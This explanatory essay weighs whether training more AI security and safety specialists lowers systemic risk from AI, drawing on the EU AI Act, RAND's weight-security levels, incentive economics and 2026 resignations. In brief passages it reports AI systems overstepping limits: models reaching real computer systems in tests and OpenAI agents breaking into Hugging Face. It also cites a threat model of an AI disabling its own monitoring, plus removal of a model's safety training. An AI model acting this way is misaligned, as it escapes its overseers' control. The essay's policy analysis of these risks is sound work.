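# Does Training More AI Security and Safety Specialists Reduce Systemic Risk from AI?

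## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Governments, charities and AI companies pay to train people to secure AI systems, research how to make them safe, or test and audit them. This spending is based on the assumption that having more of these specialists lowers the risk of large-scale harm from AI. Here, a specialist is anyone whose job is to find, prevent, measure or contain risks from AI.

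The assumption that training more specialists reduces systemic risk from AI is plausible, but as of late 2026 no study has measured how their supply affects that risk. The available evidence is indirect and comes from job markets, training programmes, security teams and older fields such as banking and nuclear power. How far this evidence applies depends on what "systemic risk" means and on the steps by which training someone could change that risk.

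### Two meanings of systemic risk

One meaning of systemic risk comes from the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on companies whose models carry it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, sets three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", where high-impact means at or above the level of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes businesses that build on a model.

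Few companies meet this definition. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, a copy of the Act's classification rule. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Their text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers.

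In the biological case, a model gives a small group enough laboratory guidance to make a dangerous pathogen that the group could not have made alone. The developer's business may run normally throughout, and most of the victims may never have used the model.

The other meaning is older and comes from finance. After the crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked three bodies how to tell which institutions could drag down the rest: the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defined systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the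 real economy. A fall in share prices that merely makes people poorer does not count. The root problem is that each bank weighs its own risks against its own returns and has little reason to count the damage its failure would do to everyone else.

AI could create systemic risk in this sense if an attacker used a model to find a flaw in software that most banks run, and attacks then succeeded at many banks in the same week and stopped payments. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the ESRB, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, describes this route through shared technology. It also distinguishes systematic from systemic risk. The risk is systematic when many institutions suffer independent attacks, and it becomes systemic when the attacks together impair what the financial system can do. The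 ESRB's scenarios are hypothetical, and it attaches no probabilities to them. In a letter that the FSB (2026) published in August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, called the effect of frontier AI (the most capable models) on cyber risk the most immediate concern, and asked for resilience at the outside technology providers that financial firms depend on.

The two meanings overlap. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the AI Act's preamble, gives as one example an event that sets off a chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity, which is close to the bankers' idea. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads the legal term as covering both risks from technological systems and risks to the systems a society runs on. Both meanings involve harm that spreads beyond the organisation where a failure starts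 and damages a whole sector, economy or society. This shared meaning is the useful one for judging whether specialists help.

The difference still matters for anyone deciding whom to train. Preventing the pathogen case is mostly up to people who work at, or have access to, a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Preventing the payments case also takes competent people at thousands of banks and software suppliers. A course that trains excellent security staff for banks may therefore do a lot to prevent the payments case without helping to prevent the pathogen case at all.

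### Who the specialists are

Security staff at AI companies mainly protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. The Code of Practice describes the daily work of protecting them fairly well. Companies that sign it agree to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, limit who can access them, and run background checks on those people.

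Safety researchers work on the model itself, studying why it might act against its developer's intentions and how to keep it under control. Evaluators and auditors, some inside the company and some outside, measure what a model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attack. The Code's indicative qualifications for evaluation teams are a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of designing a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. A short course alone provides none of these, although it may be a first step towards them.

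Government examiners check what companies tell the authorities. In the EU they work in the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Code's chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the full team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted the Commission to recruit differently, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, which had used headhunters, better pay and faster decisions to hire from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. So even these advocates of more examiners saw the problem as more than a lack of training.

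The largest group works outside AI companies, defending banks, hospitals, utilities and software firms against attackers who use AI. The ESRB expects this burden to fall disproportionately on less well-equipped financial institutions, partly because they have limited access to specialists.

Different groups can mean different things by "AI security". A researcher who worries about very advanced AI may mean protecting humanity from a system that nobody can control. A security manager at a retailer is more likely to mean keeping customer data out of the company chatbot, passing a compliance review, or using AI tools to catch intruders. The *AI security* career review from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, describes work at frontier AI companies that resembles conventional information security but needs some new techniques. Counting "AI security professionals"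 without distinguishing between their jobs will group together people who address quite different risks.

### The chain from training to lower risk

For training to lower systemic risk, several things have to happen. The training has to leave people qualified, and those people have to get jobs where the risks are. They need authority and resources, and they have to turn these into controls that people use, such as an encrypted store for model weights or a test that can hold up a release. The controls have to make incidents rarer or smaller. Finally, fewer or smaller incidents at single organisations have to add up to less risk for the whole system, which does not automatically follow when every organisation relies on the same software.

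Advocates often set out part of this chain. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, a set of technical problems in protecting the infrastructure that AI runs on, describes a process in which a policy research group identifies an objective, such as securing model weights, and a technical organisation then develops the proposal into something usable. The next step is "Once solutions exist, they are adopted." The shortlist suggests sales, industry standards, open-source software or regulation as routes to adoption, and names experienced people as the main bottleneck. They may well be the main bottleneck at the research stage, but adoption costs money and slows things down, and somebody with power over a budget or a release date has to agree to it.

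The Code of Practice is more explicit about the resources staff need. It lists human resources alongside money, information and computing power. Even highly skilled evaluators need deep access to the model, in some cases to a version with its safeguards removed, along with past test results and enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Under the same document, a shortage of qualified people can also remove outside evaluation altogether. Companies have to bring in qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models. If they search early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and still fail to appoint any, they may proceed without them. They then only have to account for the added uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

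The following example uses invented numbers to show why the weakest stage matters so much. Suppose 1,000 people finish a course and 600 of them are good enough for specialist work. Of those 600, 300 find a relevant post, but only 60 have real authority and resources in it. These 60 people put 30 controls into use, which prevent three serious incidents, one of which would have spread through a sector.

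| Stage (invented figures) | Base case | Twice the training, same rates | Twice the training, only 60 posts with authority | Same training, twice the share with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish training | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 |
| In post | 300 | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| With authority and resources | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Controls in use | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
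| Fewer serious incidents | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Fewer incidents that spread | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Training more specialists can still help when the rate at one stage is low. If one in five specialists gets authority no matter how many there are, doubling the training doubles the benefit, though from a low base. More training stops helping once a stage reaches a fixed limit. If employers will only ever give authority to 60 people, another thousand graduates achieve nothing, because authority has become the binding constraint, the one shortage that limits the result. Doubling the share of specialists with authority gives the same benefit as doubling the training at constant rates, with no extra trainees.

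Much of the disagreement about training is over the factual question of whether the later stages expand when more qualified people become available. A regulator with more applicants may open more posts, or it may be unable to because its budget is fixed for years.

### Measuring whether it works

Funders can easily count *outputs*, such as places filled, certificates awarded and graduates hired. But the spending is meant to prevent harm, which is an *outcome*. A programme can have good outputs and no effect on outcomes if a later step between training and reduced harm fails. The placement rate, the share of graduates who take the kind of job the programme trains for, falls between an output and an outcome. It measures how many graduates reached a post, but not what they were able to do there.

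Even a high placement rate can mislead, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the programme (the *counterfactual*). If 60 of 100 graduates work in AI safety a year later, but so do 45 of 100 equally promising applicants who missed out on a place, the programme moved about 15 people into the field. If some of those 15 took posts that other capable candidates would have filled, the field gained fewer than 15. The cleanest way to create a comparison group is to allocate places by lottery among suitable applicants, since motivation and talent should then be similar in both groups.

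Studies of staffing face a different problem, *reverse causation*. Companies often hire more security staff after a data breach, so a year later those with the biggest teams may have the worst records, even though the breaches caused the hiring. Larger teams also detect incidents that smaller teams miss, which raises the recorded number further. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because rich, well-managed companies both hire more specialists and buy better software, and a careless analyst will credit the specialists with all of the benefit.

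One way to avoid these problems is to use a *natural experiment*, an event that changes staffing in some places and not others for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a budget dispute freezes the hiring of inspectors in the north of a country but not in the south. Serious incidents rise from 10 to 16 a year in the north and from 10 to 12 in the south. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the southern rise of 2 from the northern rise of 6, which leaves 4 extra incidents a year as the estimated effect of the freeze. This estimate is reliable only if incidents in the north would also have risen by 2 without the freeze.

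There is little AI data for such studies so far. There are few frontier developers, and they differ in many ways. Waiting for enough cases of the worst harms on the EU's list would mean letting happen what the specialists are meant to prevent. Even in finance, where supervisors have collected data for decades, the FSB reported in October 2025 that limited data and a lack of transparency make some AI-related weaknesses, including cyber risks, particularly hard to monitor. A more basic difficulty, according to Palumbo, is that no unified theory explains how digital technology produces systemic risk in society at large, so there is no agreed measure for the last stage of the chain.

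Expert opinion provides some indirect evidence. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Three stood out: incident reporting with security information sharing, pre-release outside audits, and pre-release risk assessments. All three require skilled people, which gives the case for training some support. But the survey recorded what experts believe would work, and did not test whether audits reduce risk or whether training more auditors does.

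People who broadly accept the causal chain from training to lower risk disagree about its main bottleneck. Some say it is a shortage of qualified people, and 80,000 Hours accordingly tells readers with security experience that working in this field may be their most impactful career. Others say that specialists will not reduce risk much, however many there are, if they lack the authority to stop a release and their employers gain little from caution. Still others think AI is changing so quickly that people who begin training now will enter the field too late, with skills suited to outdated systems.

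## The case that a shortage of specialists is holding safety back

80,000 Hours argues that most of the worst outcomes from AI would follow a failure of security. A hostile state might steal model weights and use them for cyberattacks, or terrorists might get round a model's safeguards and design a virus. An AI system might quietly disable the monitoring around it. A major power might train a dangerous model in secret and set off an arms race. Stopping any of these takes people practised at finding weak points in a system. Such people are scarce in the organisations that try to govern AI, and few people combine security skill with knowledge of AI, even at frontier developers. 80,000 Hours argues that without such specialists, these organisations struggle to build technical protections or draft good policy.

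Security matters for safety because a thief who steals a model's weights can undo most safety work. As Lahav and Nevo said in *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, "you can't be safe if you're not secure." Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how his non-profit, Palisade Research, removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. A thief could try the same on a stronger model.

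Some recent failures at Anthropic were mundane. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models got into real computer systems during security tests. Someone had misconfigured an outside supplier's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They took no model weights. Experienced security engineers look for these kinds of errors. But Anthropic already had a sizeable security team by then, so the incidents are better evidence that security skill matters than that more specialists would have caught the errors.

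The claim about worst outcomes also depends on a very broad definition of security. If a secret training run is a security failure, so is every missing inspection system. And 80,000 Hours accepts that a model that is secure and does what its owner wants could still help them seize power. A broader definition lets the argument cover more harms, but preventing them takes a wider range of skills. For example, a chip designer who can make a treaty verifiable probably can't replace an engineer who protects a company's network.

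### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed account of what protecting model weights would take. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior security staff at frontier developers. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, estimated which attacks each class could carry out, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

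| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | What it asks of the security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs | Basic ability to respond to incidents |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Qualified people available at all times |
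| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security | More capacity, and experience of sophisticated, persistent attackers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers | More of that experience, skill at finding undiscovered software flaws, and the power to refuse compromises on security |
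| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers | All of the above, plus an active search for undiscovered flaws |

SL1 and SL2 mostly require thorough use of well-known measures, and the experts largely agreed on what these levels involve. A competent engineer from a large technology company could do much of this work. At SL4, however, RAND does not trust ordinary software and general-purpose chips at the most critical points, so engineers have to build the protection into the hardware.

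Designing a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold a model takes an unusual mix of skills, because the designer needs to understand both hardware security and how the model serves its users. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (an invented figure, though RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes). An intruder who can send out 100 megabytes a second can copy them in under six hours. If the hardware allows only 10 kilobytes a second, copying them takes more than six years. But the limit also applies to the model's answers to customers, and RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether any limit could stop a thief without crippling legitimate use.

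Networks also become harder to secure. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with frontier developers and government specialists, has drafted a partial standard for the top security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It calls for a network with no outside connections. Links between the network's sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. It leaves open whether even this would withstand an attack by a state, and whether developers could still train a model across several sites under its limits on data transfers.

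Counter-intelligence is the skill technology companies are least likely to have. A state can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own agent hired. The draft standard therefore sorts staff into five tiers by how sensitive their access is, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people in one such area around the clock takes at least nine employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. A developer with several sites would need dozens of people who had passed the deepest checks.

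Some of the necessary knowledge may hardly exist outside governments. Electronic equipment gives off radiation that an eavesdropper can read from a distance. Lahav and Nevo point out that governments began exploiting this four decades before a researcher made it widely known in 1985. People who have only defended companies may not know what a state agency can do today. RAND therefore asks for direct experience of state attackers at the upper security levels, and expects SL5 to require help from national security agencies.

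Protecting a developer's research ideas requires even more from its staff. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same five-level approach to the techniques that make models better. An employee can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation, so computer security alone can't protect it. The upper levels could involve isolated facilities, intensive vetting and travel restrictions, and the researchers expect some measures to need government support and years of preparation.

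It is unclear how much specialists could achieve against the most capable attackers. Some of RAND's experts thought that SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. If the first group is right, the rarest skills matter less than the advocates believe. If the second group is right, specialists could not keep the weights from a determined superpower, however many there were, but they could still stop most other thieves.

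### Where the developers stand

In 2022, Anthropic's whole security team was Ladish and one colleague, who both worked on security part-time. Ladish left that year. When he gave a talk in February 2024, the team had a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had come from Google, and Anthropic expected to double it soon. Ladish considered this tremendous progress, but he still guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3.

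The team's growth can support opposite conclusions about the shortage. A frontier developer had almost nobody protecting its weights, and specialists improved its security once they arrived. But the team grew from two part-timers to dozens of staff in about two years, with an experienced leader from a large technology company, which suggests that a well-funded employer could find people once it decided to look. This growth provides little evidence of what beginners on a training course could have added.

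*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026 and the latest outside assessment, rates frontier developers somewhat higher than Ladish does, at roughly SL3 with a few measures from SL4. It cites Anthropic's practice of letting only approved programs run and its limits on outgoing data, although Anthropic enforces those limits in its network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. On this estimate, the developers can probably resist criminal gangs but not the main state agencies. Both assessments are informed judgements by individuals, not audits against RAND's full list of measures.

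Anthropic's account is broadly consistent with this. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), as it stood in October, Anthropic hopes to remain highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights, but it does not guarantee any specific level of protection against future attackers. In *Previous goals* (2026), it accepts that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it.

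According to the same documents, in May 2026 Anthropic postponed a study of how its work would run under extreme security because it wanted the resources for a wide set of more ordinary improvements. By October it had built a prototype and begun using some of the controls. Advocates of training more specialists could fairly see the delay as a sign that capable people are scarce. But Anthropic did not specify whether it was short of people, money or computing power, and training would only help with a shortage of people.

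Ladish's argument that companies are not on track is also only partly about people. He thinks SL5 will take many highly skilled specialists, research that could last five years according to RAND's interim report, and, by his own rough guess, about a third of a developer's budget. A company that spent this much would fall behind rivals that did not, so he doubts that any will reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. He wants governments to help vet staff and guard data centres, and to lend their best attackers to test the defences. More trained people would help with all of this but would not cover the cost.

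### Having people ready before they are needed

Advocates have a good answer to the objection that employers aren't yet asking for all these specialists. By the time a crisis or a new law creates the demand, it may be too late to start training. This is an argument from *option value*, the benefit of keeping an option open even if nobody ever uses it.

Thiergart and colleagues give the clearest version of this argument. They want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings, suitable chips and capable organisations take years to develop, so work on them has to start long before that decision. Their draft is mainly about facilities, hardware and procedures, and it has no plan for training a workforce. But the same reasoning applies to people, since it takes much longer than six months to become an experienced hardware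 security engineer.

Events in 2026 showed how suddenly demand for specialists can rise. In April, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic held back its Mythos model after the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company and a small group of partners then began checking critical infrastructure and fixing bugs on a vast scale. Eight weeks later Anthropic released a public version, and within days the US government forced it to withdraw the model. Only people who already had the skills could help with the repairs.

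Rules can also create sudden demand for specialists. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, calls for outside evaluators. If no qualified evaluators are available when the requirement applies, the public loses the check they would provide.

The argument does have a limit, which a simple formula shows. Suppose that a surprise creates demand with probability *p* while the trainees' skills are still current. Let *B* be the value of the harm that ready-trained specialists would prevent, *L* the value of the harm that people hired at short notice from other fields would prevent, and *C* the cost of training. Training in advance is worthwhile if:

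*p* × (*B* − *L*) > *C*

Suppose, using invented figures, that training specialists costs $40 million, the chance of sudden demand for them is 20%, and having them ready would then prevent $500 million of harm. If nobody else could step in, the expected benefit is $100 million, well above the cost. But if engineers from banks and cloud companies could step in and prevent $400 million of that harm, the expected benefit of training people in advance falls to $20 million, half the cost.

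The argument is strongest for skills that take years to build and are rare in other industries, such as designing secure AI chips or defending against foreign intelligence services. It is much weaker for general security work, where employers can recruit from a large existing profession. The skills with the highest option value are also the hardest to teach quickly, which limits what short courses can contribute.

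### Which specialists, and what the advocates concede

80,000 Hours thinks the whole field is short of people, but that the need is most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware security. Infrastructure security means protecting the data centres, networks and software on which models run. Verification means proving what a developer or a country is doing with its chips, so that others can trust an agreement. Hardware security often supports both, for example through chips that can prove their identity or packaging that reveals tampering. People with deep security experience who also understand how modern AI systems work are the rarest of all.

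Abbey Chaver, who wrote the infrastructure shortlist and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar conclusion. She roughly estimates that the equivalent of only 40 to 60 full-time people work on the shortlisted problems. She most wants mid-career security engineers from frontier developers, the largest cloud companies or national security agencies, along with people who have built AI infrastructure and people who can write technical standards. She considers attack-testing of AI models, tests of their hacking ability and the protection of critical infrastructure important but relatively well supplied with money and talent. Training more people to attack chatbots would therefore do little to relieve the shortage she describes. Her views are personal, and she calls her investigation relatively shallow.

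Both sources also make significant concessions. 80,000 Hours says an experienced security professional can pick up the necessary AI knowledge far more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. It tells people with the right background that they are closer to qualified than almost anyone starting from scratch. It advises them to start applying for jobs now and treats further courses as optional.

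This weakens the case for training beginners more than the case for specialists in general. The quickest way to fill senior posts is to persuade experienced people to change jobs, perhaps after a short course on AI, but that mostly moves skill from one employer to another. If a bank's best engineer leaves to protect model weights, the weights are safer but the bank is more exposed, which matters if the next systemic failure starts in the payments system. Only training new people, or making existing ones more productive, increases the total supply of skill.

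Beginners also need somebody to learn from. 80,000 Hours describes a field with far more junior than senior talent, where newcomers often work without close management and may build things that nobody uses. The field is limited by its absorptive capacity, the number of new people it can supervise and use well. Adding juniors faster than the field gains seniors could worsen the shortage of supervision for some years, even if those juniors later become the seniors it lacks.

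Chaver lists several objections to security work and calls them reasonable. A superintelligent AI might evade any protection, so the effort might be better spent on making sure it has safe goals. Security might cost too much, or fail because someone persuades an employee to let them in. Better security could also increase other dangers by concentrating power in the companies that hold the models or by tempting a rival state to strike first. She still recommends the work because so few people do it and many of its techniques already exist. Those are good reasons for an individual to consider the career, but a funder can't use them to estimate how much risk another hundred graduates would remove.

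### What has to be true

The case holds only if a lack of qualified people is delaying important security work. If so, employers should have funded posts that stay open even at high salaries, and projects should be late because nobody qualified can run them. If most good candidates can't find a post, or if projects are late because managers put product launches first, a shortage of specialists isn't the main thing holding the work back.

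Training also has to produce the kind of specialist who is missing. A programme could retrain experienced engineers without leaving other critical sectors short of staff, or train beginners until an employer would trust them with the weights of a frontier model. These specialists have to be ready before the danger arrives. Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, when a beginner who started training today would probably still be junior.

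Finally, the specialists need the kind of authority that RAND requires for security teams at SL4. Only their employer can grant this authority, even if training has prepared them to use it.

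## The case that authority and incentives matter more than numbers

Employers can have good commercial reasons to give their specialists little authority. On this view, plenty of people already know how to reduce the risk, but too few organisations will hire them or act on what they find. For instance, some people who trained on US government cybersecurity scholarships could not find a government job afterwards. Where that happens, training more people mostly increases the number waiting for jobs.

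*The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore's classic version of this argument, holds that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that systems are especially prone to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer the consequences. For example, American banks had to refund a disputed card payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks spent more on security than American ones but still suffered more fraud, perhaps because staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously became careless.

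### Why companies hire and heed too few specialists

A company pays the full cost of its security, including salaries, equipment and sales lost when a launch is delayed, but much of the harm from a security failure falls on other people. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, call this an agency problem, meaning that the people who make a decision are not the ones who bear its consequences. A data breach can badly hurt the customers and employees whose details leak, but it often does little harm to the company that held the data.

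Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an *externality*. A company that counts only its own losses will stop hiring when one more specialist would still save the public far more than the salary. The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows, because the owners lose nothing more once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

An example with invented numbers shows why cheaper specialists don't close the gap. Suppose a company with no specialists would cause $160 million of expected harm a year, and every ten specialists it hires halve the remaining harm. The first ten prevent $80 million of harm, the next ten $40 million, then $20 million, $10 million and $5 million. Ten specialists cost $6 million a year. Society benefits most if the company hires 40, because the fourth group prevents $10 million of harm and the fifth only $5 million. But if the company bears only 10% of the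 harm, the first ten save it $8 million and the second ten only $4 million, so it stops at ten.

| Scenario (invented figures) | Cost of ten specialists | Company's share of the harm | Company hires | Best number for society | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6 million | 10% | 10 | 40 | $80 million |
| Training cuts the cost by a quarter | $4.5 million | 10% | 10 | 50 | $80 million |
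| Training halves the cost | $3 million | 10% | 20 | 50 | $40 million |
| The law raises the company's share | $6 million | 50% | 30 | 40 | $20 million |

Cutting the cost of specialists by a quarter doesn't lead the company to hire more of them, and its shortfall grows because the number that would be best for society rises. Halving the cost halves the remaining harm, but the company still hires 30 fewer specialists than it should. Making the company bear half the harm achieves more than halving the cost.

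If the company can hire people one at a time, the size of the gap follows a simple rule. The company stops where its share *s* of the harm that one more specialist would prevent equals the salary. Society would stop where the whole of that harm equals the salary. Between those two points, the benefit of one more specialist has to shrink by a factor of 1/*s*, and every ten specialists halve it, so:

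gap = 10 × log₂(1/*s*)

With *s* at 10%, the gap is about 33 people, whatever the salary. This result depends on harm halving at a steady rate, but under other reasonable assumptions a company that bears little of the harm will still hire too few people.

The same logic applies to specialists a company already employs. Suppose one of them recommends delaying a launch by a month. The delay would cost the company $50 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $20 million. The specialist is right that the delay is worthwhile overall, but the company launches anyway because delaying would leave it $30 million worse off. Hiring a second specialist who agreed with the first would not change that.

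### What larger fines did in the UK

Koutroumpis and colleagues used two changes to British law to test whether companies hire more specialists when they have to bear more of the harm. From 2015, the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could impose certain fines without having to prove substantial damage and distress. In 2018, a new law raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater.

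The researchers used more than 5,000 of the regulator's past actions to work out which industries it was most likely to pursue. They used difference-in-differences to compare job adverts in high-exposure and low-exposure industries within the same commuting areas. In the exposed industries, the share of adverts asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% after the first change and by up to 52% after the second. A 52% rise would, for example, take the share from 20 adverts in 1,000 to about 30.

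This is good evidence that these companies were short of security staff partly because they had too little reason to want them. Earlier American research cited by Koutroumpis and colleagues found that companies did little extra hiring even after a breach. The British companies responded to the prospect of a fine, although the increase came from those that relied heavily on data and was larger among those with plenty of cash.

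But a job advert shows only what an employer wants, and the study did not measure whether anyone suitable took the jobs or whether breaches became rarer. The tougher regime also reduced the rate at which new firms appeared in the exposed industries by up to 12%, and raised the rate at which firms there closed by up to 13%.

Fines are also likely to work better against data breaches than against AI catastrophes. Breaches are common, their victims survive to report them, and most companies could afford the penalty. A fine after a catastrophe is a weak deterrent for a company that the catastrophe would bankrupt anyway. For the worst AI risks, rules would have to apply before the harm occurs, so someone would need the power to delay or stop a model.

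### Who can stop a release

AI companies' published policies are often vague about who has the final say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for handling catastrophic risks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

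The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three other companies scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the 12 companies scored nothing for involving internal auditors. Several also measured their risk relative to competitors, so one developer could use another's low standards to justify its own.

The finding that most weakens the case for more specialists is that the companies could fix much of their weak governance by copying one another. A company that adopted the best commitment already made by any of the 12 on each governance criterion would score 75% for governance, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in the study. Changes such as giving a risk officer a veto don't require a research breakthrough or more specialists.

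The scores are limited because they measure only what companies wrote down. A safety team might have influence that no document mentions, or a company might have a good policy that everyone ignores. A written commitment still gives specialists something to cite when a manager wants to continue, but companies can withdraw it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks.

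### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. People at Anthropic did understand, he wrote, but they were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about the authority of specialists than the publicity suggested. He worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, so he was not a safety specialist whose warnings managers had ignored. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."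 But he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who spoke up only after getting rich, although he still held OpenAI shares.

Coxon's account also shows a limit of the simple externality argument. If an AI system killed everyone, the executives who built it would die too, so they can hardly be ignoring the harm because it falls on somebody else. The race provides a different explanation. Each developer thinks that if it stops, a less careful rival will take the lead, so stopping would achieve nothing. More specialists at one company would not change that belief, but an agreement binding all the companies might. Coxon was optimistic that the American companies could reach one.

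David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is more relevant. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), adds that he led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Robinson blamed the culture, even though his work gave him good reason to believe in better rules and more thorough reports.

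"My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices," he wrote in *The Atlantic*, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He instead blamed OpenAI's trial-and-error approach, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He argued that this guarantees some failures, and that those failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was OpenAI's own AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

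OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International also reported that the company was pausing training around the time Robinson left. If safety concerns led to the pause, someone at OpenAI had the power to pause training because of them.

Robinson wants frontier developers to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with layers of backup and careful, labour-intensive planning, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*. A company that took his advice would probably need far more specialists than it has now. So his essay supports the view that authority and culture have to change first, but it gives no reason to think that the number of specialists would stay unimportant afterwards.

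Staff who can't stop a release may still be able to warn others about it, though at some risk to their jobs. Shortly before Robinson left, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information. 凤凰网 reported that Joshua Achiam, formerly the company's chief futurist, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved mattered a great deal. OpenAI had not given enough detail for outsiders to tell whether it was protecting trade secrets or silencing a warning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) found no reported link between these departures and Robinson's.

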